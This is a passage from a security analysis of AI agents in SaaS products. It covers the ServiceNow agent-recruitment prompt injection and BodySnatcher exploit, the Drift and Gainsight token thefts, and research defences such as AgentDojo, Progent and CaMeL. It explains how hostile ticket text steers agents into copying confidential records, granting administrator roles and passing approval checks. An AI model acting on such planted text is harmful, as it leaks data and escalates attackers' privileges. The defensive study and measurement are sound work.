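Read access and write access need separate decisions. An assistant that only answers questions about cases can use a read-only account. If it also has to update cases, the vendor can give it functions that change particular fields, such as status, but not contact details, passwords or permissions. This is less convenient for users, who have to open a customer's record to correct an address themselves.

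### ServiceNow: agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow's assistant, Now Assist, divides work among several agents, each with its own tools. Each agent can therefore be limited to the tools its task requires, as the principle of least privilege recommends. An agent that sorts tickets needs only to read them, and another can have the tools to change records. In November 2025, however, AppOmni, which sells security software for SaaS products, published an attack in which the less privileged agent got the more privileged one to act for it.

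Now Assist lets agents find each other and share a task that one of them cannot complete alone. Three conditions have to hold, and by default all of them did:

- The language model supports this kind of discovery, as both models that ServiceNow offered at the time did.
- The agents belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically puts agents in one team when a customer deploys them to the same chat assistant.
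- The agents are "discoverable", which ServiceNow sets when a customer publishes them.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel for administrators: one that categorised and summarised tickets, and one that could read, create and update records across ServiceNow's task tables. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and filed a ticket containing instructions for a model.

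When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with that ticket, the agent lacked the tools to carry out the instructions, so ServiceNow's software found the record-management agent. That agent read a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The agents had the administrator's permissions because Now Assist by default uses the permissions of whoever starts the conversation. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents where the system allowed outgoing mail.

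No outside service took part, but as with the ChatGPT plugins, a stranger's text decided which component ran next. The limits on the ticket-sorting agent meant little, because its effective reach was:

reach of an agent = (all tools in its team) ∩ (what the current user may do)

If a company puts 12 agents with four tools each in one team, a hostile ticket read by any of them may give an attacker access to all 48 tools. Splitting the agents into four teams of three limits the attacker to 12 tools, and giving an agent that reads strangers' tickets its own team limits the attacker to four. AppOmni recommends separate teams for this reason, but accepts that an attacker can still misuse the tools within a team.

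ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello agreed in a sense, saying in The Hacker News (2025) that it "isn't a bug in the AI" but follows from default settings. It is reasonable to call this a configuration problem, since a customer can prevent the attack. But AppOmni found that most administrators did not know the components behind discovery existed, so they could not make informed decisions about the settings. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, and it did not measure how many customers had a risky combination.

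Salesforce added multi-agent orchestration to Agentforce in its Summer '26 release. The feature routes tasks to specialised agents and shares context across channels. A customer who reviews each agent separately will miss what the agents can do together.

### A ticket as an outbound channel

The copied ticket also matters for version B of the ticket summariser. Version B's only outbound channel was its links, and that channel closed once ordinary code controlled them. Suppose the vendor then gives the model one tool, for writing a note on the open ticket. The feature still has no plugins and sends no email.

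If customers can see those notes when they check their tickets online, an attacker can again use them to get data out. A hostile ticket can make the model search other customers' tickets and write what it finds in a note, which the attacker reads by logging in. Data can leak through any place where the model can write and an outsider can read, even inside the vendor's own product.

The vendor could keep the notes internal, or limit the search to the open ticket whenever the model is about to write. Limiting writes to the open ticket would not help, because the attacker can read that ticket. The vendor could also restrict the model's output to a fixed set of values. For example, an agent that categorises tickets can return one of ten codes, which ordinary software checks and saves. A hostile ticket could then be put in the wrong category, but the code could not contain another customer's details.

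### BodySnatcher: when the user is someone else

All of these limits depend on the software identifying its user correctly. In October 2025 Costello found a flaw in ServiceNow that let someone with no account act as any user by giving that user's email address. AppOmni named it BodySnatcher and published the details in January 2026.

ServiceNow lets employees use its chatbot from other products, such as Slack. The outside product proves its identity with a secret, and ServiceNow then links the person in the chat to a ServiceNow account. According to AppOmni, the connections ServiceNow added for AI agents had two serious errors. Every customer's system came with the same secret, so anyone who learned it could use it on any of those systems. The software also linked a person to an account by email address alone, without a password or a second login step.

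These errors would have done limited harm with the older chatbot, which could follow only the paths its developers had defined. The best attack AppOmni found against it was to send support staff a misleading message that appeared to come from an administrator. But the same connection could also start AI agents, including ones the customer had never deployed to a chat channel, as long as they were active.

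According to AppOmni's description of this attack, one of the agents that ServiceNow supplied to all customers could create records in any table, including the one for user accounts. Costello, acting as an administrator, had the agent create a new account and give it the administrator role. He then reset the new account's password and logged in with full control of the system.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the BodySnatcher flaw, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later, updating the systems it hosts and providing updates for customers who run their own. CISA recorded no exploitation as of January 2026. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. The company has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells protection against such flaws, but full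 control of a customer's system is among the most serious results a flaw can have.

Permission inheritance gave no protection because the attacker, impersonating an administrator, inherited all the administrator's permissions. Limits on the agents' tools would still have limited the damage. If the record agent had been able to create only tickets, the attacker could have filed false tickets but not created an account. The flaw began as a failure to check identity, but ServiceNow's record also correctly classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges".

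ServiceNow changed the secret and removed the powerful agent. A static secret has the same weakness as the access tokens that attackers stole from Salesloft's Drift product in 2025. AppOmni therefore also advises customers to require multi-factor authentication before linking accounts, review new agents before deployment, and turn off unused agents, since an outsider could have used an idle agent in this attack. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

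### When human approval stops an action

ServiceNow customers can set each tool to run autonomously or under supervision. In supervised mode, the software asks the user to approve the action before the tool runs. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email. The company says this drastically reduces the risk but gives no measurements.

Approval would have affected the five attacks very differently. AppOmni tested it against BodySnatcher, and the other results below are inferences from how each attack worked.

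| Attack | Would approval have stopped it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | No, unless it covered searches | The page loaded the image without running an action |
| PipeLeak | Probably | The employee could have seen an email to a stranger |
| Einstein record changes | Probably | The user had asked a question, not for any change |
| Now Assist recruitment | Probably | The administrator had not asked to copy another ticket |
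| BodySnatcher | No | The attacker gave the approval |

BodySnatcher is the clearest failure. The record tool was in supervised mode, and the software required confirmation from the person in the conversation, who was the attacker, before creating the account and again before assigning the administrator role. The attacker couldn't see the requests because the replies went to another address, but waited a few seconds and sent an approval anyway.

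An approval is useful only if it comes from someone other than the attacker. Zapier's fix for the 2023 plugin attack required the user to confirm while logged in, which is stronger than a "yes" in the chat. For an action such as creating an administrator, the software can ask for a fresh login or send the request to a second person. Agentforce's confirmation for password resets may have the same problem. If the agent is talking to a customer, the confirmation protects that customer from hidden instructions, but an impostor in the same chat would approve the reset.

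The person also has to see what will happen. A request such as "Update the ticket?" gives the administrator almost no information. Ordinary code should show the exact record, the new text and the recipient from the call the software is about to run. A description written by the model is less reliable because the attacker may have influenced it. The code can also flag anything unusual, such as a recipient who has never written to the company before.

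An administrator who approves each step separately can still miss an attack, because reading and updating tickets are both ordinary work for a record-management agent. The copying in the Now Assist attack becomes obvious only when the administrator sees where the new text came from. Administrators are more likely to notice the copying if the software shows both steps together before either runs.

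Customers can also remove these checks by accident. ServiceNow has a system setting, off by default, that makes an agent run all its tools autonomously if at least one of them is autonomous. If someone turns it on, an agent with a harmless lookup tool that needs no approval will also run its record-changing tools without approval.

### Approving by habit

People stop reading approval requests that are nearly always harmless. Suppose an employee approves 60 actions a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. A hostile one appears about every 167 working days. Until then, reading carefully takes half an hour a day, at 30 seconds per request, and brings no visible benefit.

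A persistent attacker can get past even good reviewers. If reviewers catch 95 percent of hostile requests and the attacker submits 20 web forms, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. This treats each attempt as independent, which is too pessimistic if a reviewer reports the first suspicious request and the company then blocks the rest. The software should therefore alert someone when a request is rejected, rather than just move on to the next task.

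Salesforce's Einstein white paper describes "mindful friction", a way to keep users' attention by interrupting a task only where they need to think. For instance, the software might flag a possibly toxic draft and ask for a careful review. Salesforce gives no figures on whether people then read more carefully. Its August 2025 changes moved away from this approach, and the company warned that service agents would ask for confirmation more often.

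A vendor can reconcile the two by asking less often about actions that are easy to undo. Of the employee's 60 daily actions, 45 might be internal notes, 12 might be messages to the address in a customer's record, and three might change contact details or write to a new address. Asking only about the last three cuts interruptions by 95 percent. The software can log the notes and let the employee reverse them.

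This works only if the vendor sorts the actions correctly. A note counts as a message if the customer can read it, as the attacker's ticket in ServiceNow showed. The 12 messages to known addresses are safe only if nobody has changed those addresses, so a change of contact details needs approval even though an employee can easily reverse it. If the messages can contain other customers' data, the vendor also has to limit what the model reads before writing them, because an employee who recognises the recipient may approve a message without reading all of it.

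## Salesloft Drift, 2025: access tokens stolen from a connected chat product

Approval steps can't stop an attacker who uses the assistant's credentials to open records directly. In August 2025 attackers did this to hundreds of companies that used Drift, an AI website chat product from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. The attackers stole the access tokens that Drift held for its customers and used them with ordinary scripts, without manipulating a model. The attack would have worked just as well if Drift had been a chatbot with fixed replies.

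### How the attackers got the tokens

Drift ran the chat with visitors on a company's website and exchanged data with the company's other software, such as Salesforce, Slack and Gmail. It stored OAuth access tokens and refresh tokens for many of these connections. A program uses a refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires, without anyone having to log in again.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began in March 2025 in Salesloft's GitHub account, where the attackers downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for stored secrets. They later got into Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens. The first known use of a customer's token came more than four months after the first intrusion.

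CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered its GitHub account or why it stored the tokens in that cloud environment. Mandiant's final summary says that the attackers used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens but does not explain how they obtained them.

### What the tokens opened

From 8 to 18 August the attackers exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. The attackers searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 9 August they also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

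Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure doesn't show how many of them lost data, or how much they lost.

Cloudflare, a network security company, published the most detailed account by a victim. It used Drift to let website visitors contact its staff and kept its support cases in Salesforce. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the attackers logged in with the Drift credential on 12 August and listed every type of record in its Salesforce system. Over the next few days they counted accounts and users, studied how the support team handled cases, and checked Salesforce's limits on data requests. On 17 August they exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

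Customers sometimes paste keys or logs into support cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. Read access to one system can therefore give an attacker the credentials to change things in another.

The results at other companies depended on what they had connected and how:

| Company | What the attackers reached |
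|---|---|
| Cloudflare | The text of support cases and customers' contact details, but no attachments |
| Palo Alto Networks | Business contacts, internal sales account data and basic case data |
| Elastic | One email account connected to Drift; its Salesforce system was unaffected |
| Okta | Nothing, because Salesforce rejected the stolen token |

The Palo Alto Networks entry comes from the company's advisory, as SC Media reported it. The other entries come from Cloudflare, from Elastic and from Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025).

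### Revoking the tokens

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. This ended the attackers' access through those tokens, but they had finished at Cloudflare three days earlier. Cloudflare first heard on 23 August that it was affected.

Salesloft initially said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen email tokens. Google revoked those tokens, and Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September.

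Salesloft could revoke all customers' OAuth tokens at once. But some customers had connected products with API keys they managed themselves, and they had to revoke each key in the product it gave access to. A company that had lost track of its connections could easily miss a key.

### Why an integration is a standing privilege

An integration usually keeps its access even when no task is running, which is contrary to least privilege. Suppose a website has 200 chats a day and the chat product needs Salesforce for five seconds in each. The product uses its access for about 17 minutes a day, but someone who steals the token can use it for all 24 hours.

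The token may also grant far more access than the feature needs. Cloudflare's chat box let visitors contact the company, but its token could also read the support cases of people who had never used the chat. Broad permissions let a supplier add features without asking each customer for more access, but the customer bears the extra risk from the first day, even if it never uses those features.

Another company stores the token. Cloudflare could check its own systems but could not see how Salesloft protected its code or its AWS environment. A supplier that holds tokens for hundreds of companies is also a more valuable target than most of those companies are individually, which helps explain why attackers would spend months inside its systems.

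### What narrower tokens would have limited

Narrow permissions would have reduced what the attackers could take. If Cloudflare's credential had only allowed creating new enquiries, the attackers could have filed false ones but not exported old cases. This kind of limit worked for Google accounts, where the stolen email tokens opened only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift, and no others in the same organisation.

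Some companies want a website chatbot to tell customers how their cases are progressing, so the chatbot needs some access to case records. The records system could require a case number and return one case at a time, with no function for listing or exporting cases. Staff would then lose any reports the chat product built from all the cases. Cloudflare now advises companies to give every outside application only the access its function needs, and never to connect a supplier through an administrator's account.

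Short credential lifetimes are less reliable. After the incident, Cloudflare began replacing its integration credentials weekly. The attackers exported the data about 4.5 days after their first login, so a weekly replacement on a randomly chosen day would have had about a 65 percent chance (4.5 ÷ 7) of happening before the export but after the login. But the export took only minutes, so an attacker who expected the replacement could have exported the data on the first day.

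Replacing a stolen token also fails if the attacker can get back into the supplier's token storage and take the new one. Making access tokens expire after an hour gives little protection if the thief also has the refresh token. Short lifetimes help most with old tokens that someone copied and forgot, or that remain in a backup.

Address restrictions stopped the attack on Okta, which sells login and identity software. Clari/Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of internet addresses. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept the connection only from approved addresses, so the stolen token failed when the attackers tried it from elsewhere. Drift had declared its addresses before the attack, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), so other customers could have set the same rule.

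Okta's security chief told CyberScoop about a "short burst of attempts" from outside the approved address range. According to CyberScoop, many companies skip address restrictions because they must set them up by hand, with help from every supplier in the chain. Okta also complains that many SaaS products don't offer them at all. Even where available, these restrictions would not stop an attacker who sent requests from inside Drift's own systems, because the address would look normal.

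A stricter method ties the token to the program that received it. The program has to prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. Okta promotes one version, called DPoP, and sells products that support it. Tying the tokens to a key would have stopped an attacker who had only the tokens, but not one who had also stolen the key from the same environment.

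### What plugin-free design removes

The controls above make a stolen token less useful. In a plugin-free design, the model's feature has no such token, so no outside company needs to hold one.

The vendor of version C of the ticket summariser is in Salesloft's position because it holds tokens for its customers' mailboxes and files. If it has 700 customers with 50 connected workers each, it stores 35,000 mailbox tokens, and an attacker who breaks into its systems can read all those mailboxes. A break-in at the vendor of version B would still expose help-desk tickets, which is serious, but the feature holds nothing that gives access to customers' email.

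Users give up what version C's plugins could do. For simpler needs, a vendor can sometimes use a one-way connection instead of a two-way one. For example, a website chat box could send enquiries to an address that accepts new messages but returns no records. Staff would then have to look up the visitor's history themselves.

A rule that covers only the model would miss most of this risk, because a company can buy a plugin-free summariser and still connect a dozen ordinary products to the same help desk. In autumn 2025 attackers broke into Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, and used its stolen tokens to enter customers' Salesforce systems. Okta says the same method was used against Drift, and that more than 200 organisations had their tokens exposed in the Gainsight breach. Buyers therefore need to ask about every integration that can reach the data, whether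 or not it contains a model.

### Vercel and Context.ai, 2026

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, reported a related case in April 2026. It began at Context.ai, a company whose AI office suite let agents act in users' other applications. In their published statements, neither company describes manipulation of a model.

Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that someone gained access to its AWS environment in March and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some users. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai, Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this broad access to its Google Workspace.

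According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From there they reached internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, the settings that an application loads when it runs. These variables could include passwords and API keys, even though customers had not marked them as sensitive. Vercel told the affected customers to replace them. Neither company explains exactly how the stolen token led to control of the whole Google account.

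Context.ai detected the intrusion in March, shut down the environment and told one customer. It learned about the stolen tokens a month later, partly from Vercel. Shutting down a product does not cancel tokens already stolen from it, so the company that issued them or the user who granted them has to revoke them.

This attack could have hit Vercel even if its own products had no plugins, because one employee connected an outside tool. An administrator can prevent that by blocking connections to company accounts until someone has reviewed the tool and the permissions it requests. Employees then have to wait for new tools, and some will use personal accounts instead.

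### Asana's connector: a leak without a thief

Asana, a work-management product, had a different problem in 2025 with its MCP server, which lets customers' AI assistants search projects, create tasks and write reports. Asana released the server on 1 May and took it offline on 4 June after finding a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another.

UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, reports no sign that attackers used the bug or that anyone saw another organisation's data. The exposure was limited to what the connector's users had permission to open. Nudge Security says this could include tasks, comments and uploaded files, and cites Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected. Asana asked customers to review anything they had obtained through the connector and delete what wasn't theirs.

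Customers waited 12 days for an explanation. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces Asana's status messages, which described the outage on 5 June as maintenance and first mentioned a bug on 16 June.

The fault was in the code that answered the assistants' requests. The requests themselves may have been proper, and no one had to mislead a model. Asana's notice does not describe the error, but this kind of error can occur when a server saves the answer to "list overdue tasks" for reuse without recording which tenant sent the request. The server may then give that answer to the next tenant who sends the same request.

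Every new way into a SaaS product has to separate tenants correctly, even if the main application has done so for years. A plugin-free feature can reduce the risk by fetching data through the code that already displays it, as Slack AI did. If its developers write new search code, they can still expose one tenant's data to another, even without a connector. The vendor can test for this by creating two tenants with different data, sending the same requests from both, and checking that neither receives the other's records.

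### The model's provider and its suppliers

A feature with no plugins may still depend on an outside company to run the model. Version A of the ticket summariser sends each ticket to such a company, which has suppliers of its own.

In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, which it used to analyse visits to its developer platform. Mixpanel reported in *Our response to a recent security incident* that it had detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November. An attacker got into part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI published a notice the next day.

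OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that the exported data may have included:

- account holders' names and email addresses;
- their approximate location, browser and operating system;
- the websites that had referred them;
- their user or organisation IDs.

The breach did not expose chats, API requests, usage data, passwords, API keys, session tokens, payment details or government IDs. OpenAI first said that it affected users of its API. On 19 December, OpenAI added that it also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer platform. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

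For a SaaS vendor that used OpenAI's API, the breach could therefore have exposed its developers' names but not its customers' tickets, a much smaller loss than Cloudflare's. Attackers could still use the names for phishing, which OpenAI warned about. A developer who was deceived might reveal the vendor's API key, which would let the attacker run up charges and perhaps read files the vendor had stored with OpenAI.

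A breach at a company that handles prompts, which Mixpanel did not, could be far worse, even if each prompt contains very little. Suppose the vendor's customers summarise 20,000 tickets a day and the model's provider keeps prompts for 30 days. The provider then holds 600,000 tickets, although the model processed only one at a time. The vendor can reduce this exposure by choosing a provider that deletes prompts immediately, by removing names and keys before sending the text, or by running the model inside its own systems. Self-hosting may mean a weaker model or higher costs, and deleting prompts leaves less evidence for investigating faults and abuse.

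Even so, sending a ticket to a provider is less risky than giving the provider a token for the help desk. The provider receives only what the vendor's server sends, and someone who steals that text cannot use it to fetch the rest of the database. With a token like Drift's, a thief could keep reading new records until someone noticed the theft and revoked the token.

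## Research systems that restrict tools, 2024–2026: what the measurements show

The effect of each restriction in Copilot, Agentforce and the other products above is mostly inferred from how the attack worked. Since 2024, researchers have also measured such effects by giving a model a set of tools, planting hostile text in the data those tools return, and counting how often attacks succeed with and without a restriction.

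### How researchers test a restriction

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that researchers still use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran it on 13 models from six providers. The test simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in total. It has 97 user tasks, such as summarising a day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to an outsider.

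The researchers paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives (40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases. The attacker can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in an email or on a web page. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account, because a model acting as judge might fall for the same hostile text. The test produces three figures:

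- usefulness without attack, the share of tasks that the model completes when nobody interferes;
- usefulness under attack, the share of cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects;
- attack success rate, the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

The attack success rate means little without the other two figures, because a system that blocked every tool call would have a rate of zero and be almost useless. The rate also depends on the quality of the attack. In one comparison, hostile text succeeded in 45.8 percent of cases when it used no name for the user, but in only 23.2 percent when it used the wrong name. A low rate can therefore result from a strong defence or a weak attack. Debenedetti and colleagues made AgentDojo extensible so that others could add attacks aimed at a particular defence.

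Debenedetti and colleagues reported that 2024 models completed less than 66 percent of the tasks even without an attack. They also reported that more capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task too. Those model scores are now out of date, but the comparison of defences is less dated.

### Choosing tools before reading anything

In one of those defences, the model selected the tools it would need for the user's request before it read any outside data, and the software withheld the rest. For a request to summarise email, the model could select the tool that reads messages and leave out the one that sends them.

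This restriction lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5 percent. In the team's comparison of attack wordings, GPT-4o without a defence carried out the attacker's goal in just under half of cases. The restriction worked because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attacks paired with them required sending or changing something.

In 17 percent of the cases, about 107 of the 629, the tools that the task needs are also enough for the attack, so even a perfect selection of tools would not block it. For example, an assistant that has to email a customer must have an email tool, which an attacker can then try to use through hostile text. Selecting tools in advance also fails when the user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says, because the tools needed depend on what the email contains.

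Hostile text could also instruct the model to wait until a later request in the same conversation makes the tool needed for the attack available, much as Zenity's instructions to Einstein took effect on a follow-up question. AgentDojo does not test this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and also found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

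### Rules on every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts both which tools a model may call and what it may pass to them. It sits between the model and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on the values passed to it, such as limiting email to one address. Prohibitions override permissions, and a call that matches no rule is blocked. By default, the model receives an error message when a call is blocked and can continue the task another way.

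Nobody could write such rules by hand for every possible request, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before reading any outside data. The model can propose changes as the work proceeds. For example, if the assistant learns that the user's Slack name is alice, the rules can narrow from allowing any Slack message to allowing only messages to alice.

An attacker may influence these proposals, because the model that writes them now reads outside text. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

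A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Any other change needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by exact methods, makes the comparison, so the outcome does not depend on a model's judgement. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink.

This guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest and that the attacker controls only what the tools return. SearchLeak would have violated these assumptions because the attacker's text reached Copilot as the user's request.

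Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both as the assistant and to write the rules. Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another test, Agent Security Bench. The researchers report that the assistant stayed useful in both tests.

Those figures do not measure the guarantee, because the researchers set the system to approve every expansion, as a careless user might, so the comparison of old and new rules never blocked anything. The low rates show how well a model can write rules for these tasks. On AgentDojo, rules drafted from the user's request alone already brought the rate down to 2.5 percent, so most of the protection came from decisions the model made before it read any hostile text. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval, few enough that a person might read them.

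*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls and for depending on rules that are easy to get wrong. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the gap in coverage. Progent would not have stopped the link in Slack AI's answer or the image in EchoLeak, because both were text the model wrote. It also cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as a product page that gets an assistant to recommend that product.

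MiniScope, a 2025 system by Zhu and colleagues, restricts what access tokens permit. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it works out which OAuth scopes contain others, then uses an integer program to choose the best set of scopes under a cost model.

The weight given to each permission matters because there may be no single smallest permission. Suppose a task needs one customer's latest message. One scope might open all mail from the past week, and another might open a single folder with ten years of mail. Neither scope contains the other, so somebody has to decide which would be worse to expose. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope does not discuss whether its best answer is the only one.

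### Version C under Progent

Suppose a worker using version C of the ticket summariser asks it to check whether other customers have the same fault, look up the manufacturer's notice and email the customer. The ticket contains hostile instructions for the model to collect private data and send it out.

| Stage | Rules in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The worker makes the request | Read this ticket, search tickets, fetch web pages, email this ticket's customer | The model has not yet read the ticket |
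| The model reads the ticket | As before, but web pages only from the manufacturer's site and email only to the customer's recorded address | Both changes narrow the rules, so they take effect automatically |
| Hostile text asks for the worker's mailbox | Unchanged | The call fails unless someone approves an expansion |
| Hostile text asks for other customers' details in the email | Unchanged | The call matches the rules, so the email goes out |

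Version C had up to 36 leak paths. During this task, the model cannot read the mailbox or stored files. That leaves two sources of untrusted text (tickets and web pages), one private store (tickets) and three outbound channels (email to the customer, requests to the manufacturer's site, and links in the answer), so there are at most 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 paths.

The links remain because Progent doesn't check the answer's text. The email remains because the customer who wrote the hostile ticket is also the person the worker wants to write to. A rule can check the address, but not where the words in the message came from.

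If the model takes the manufacturer's web address from the ticket, a hostile ticket can supply the attacker's address instead. Progent accepts the resulting change to the web rule without approval because it narrows access from "any web page" to "pages on the attacker's site". The attacker gains nothing that the original rule did not already allow, but the original rule was too broad. The vendor could add a fixed rule that blocks every site except those of known manufacturers. Progent applies fixed rules before the ones that the model writes.

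### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others presented in their 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, can stop the email in the last row of that table. It separates the model that plans the task from the text that might be hostile:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out the tool calls and how the result of one feeds into the next.
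2. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as a product number in a ticket, another model extracts it. That model has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It labels each value with its origin and checks a policy before every tool call.

Hostile text in the ticket cannot add a call to the program, because the program is written before a model reads the ticket. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) see another advantage in writing the plan as code, because standard program analysis can then examine what it will do and where its data will go.

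In version C, the interpreter would label the body of the email as partly drawn from other customers' tickets. The vendor's policy could restrict such text to the company's workers, and the interpreter would then refuse to send it to the customer. This would enforce the rule that Slack AI lacked, under which everyone who receives an output must be allowed to read everything that influenced it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an ordinary sandbox permits outgoing email, hostile text can make the model hide private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks where the data came from.

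The label also blocks legitimate uses. The worker asked whether other customers had the fault, but the label would block the answer "three others reported it last week" because it draws on those customers' tickets. The vendor would have to write an exception, such as one for counts without names. Tasks in which the next step depends on a document's contents are even harder, because the program has to be written before the document is read.

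CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantee, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84 percent an undefended system completed.

The guarantee covers which calls run and where data may go, but not whether the data is true. A hostile ticket can still give a false product number, and the program will look up the wrong notice. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the design needs tools with a clear meaning, such as "send this message to this person". A policy can do little to constrain an assistant that clicks points on a screen. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also warns that some features of Python make it difficult to prove how information flows through a program, and proposes a purpose-built language instead.

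### Showing only the next tool

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes risk-aware causal gating, a method that hides tools from the model until it needs them. Each tool must have a description listing the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its risk level. A risky tool also has authorising facts, such as a confirmed recipient. Software finds the most efficient chain of tools from the present facts to the goal and offers the model the next tool in the chain. It keeps a risky tool hidden until a trusted step, such as a confirmation from the user, has supplied the authorising facts.

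The software compares possible chains by a score:

score = number of tools + λ × total risk

A tool has a risk of 0 if it only reads, 1 if it makes a reversible change, and 4 if it acts irreversibly or outside the system. The vendor sets λ according to how much it wants to avoid risk. At the default of λ = 2, one high-risk tool adds as much to the score as nine harmless steps.

One of the test tasks is much like the ticket summariser. The user asks for a summary of a colleague's email, and the model receives tools to search, read and summarise. It never receives the tools that send or delete, so nothing in the email can make it use them.

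The guarantee is that the model cannot call a hidden tool, however persuasive the hostile text is. It holds only if the software rejects calls to hidden tools, the tool descriptions are correct, and hostile text cannot create an authorising fact. Iyer and Babu say the defence fails if an attacker can forge such a fact.

The evaluation used 182 simulated tasks with a registry of 100 tools, and 80 of the tasks contained planted attacks. A scripted agent that always obeyed hostile text carried out every attack when it could see all the tools. Offering only the next useful tool, regardless of risk, reduced the attack success rate to 25 percent, and the risk gate reduced it to zero. The rate also fell from 25 percent to zero for each of seven real models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B.

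That uniform 25 percent probably reflects the test more than the models. Where the provider's interface allowed it, the software forced the model to pick a tool from a list that usually contained only the next one, so the model had little opportunity to refuse.

The test is also a weak measure of lost usefulness, because every method completed every task at the default setting. At a poor setting, λ = 0.5, half of the tasks that required a risky action failed, and overall completion fell to 89 percent. The default setting used about 17 percent more tokens per task than filtering without the risk gate, partly because of the extra confirmation steps.

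A vendor copying this design should check what counts as confirmation, because in the test, reading an email is enough to confirm the recipient of a reply, based on verified details about the message. The sending tool therefore becomes available just after the model has read a possibly hostile email, and the gate does not check the address or text that the model then gives the tool. In version C, the worker should confirm the recipient, and rules like Progent's should check the address and text.

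### How models use the privileges they have

All these systems are designed for models that may obey hostile text. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often current models do so when nothing restrains them. They connected four models to 122 real tools on ten MCP servers, including tools for cloud systems, databases, email and files. A language model generated 100 honest requests and 50 attacks, and gave each attack a plausible justification.

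The researchers tested each model on 500 attack cases in each of two modes. In step-by-step mode, the model chose each tool after seeing the previous result. In planning mode, it first wrote a complete plan to guide its work.

| Model | Attack success, step by step | Attack success, with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
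| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

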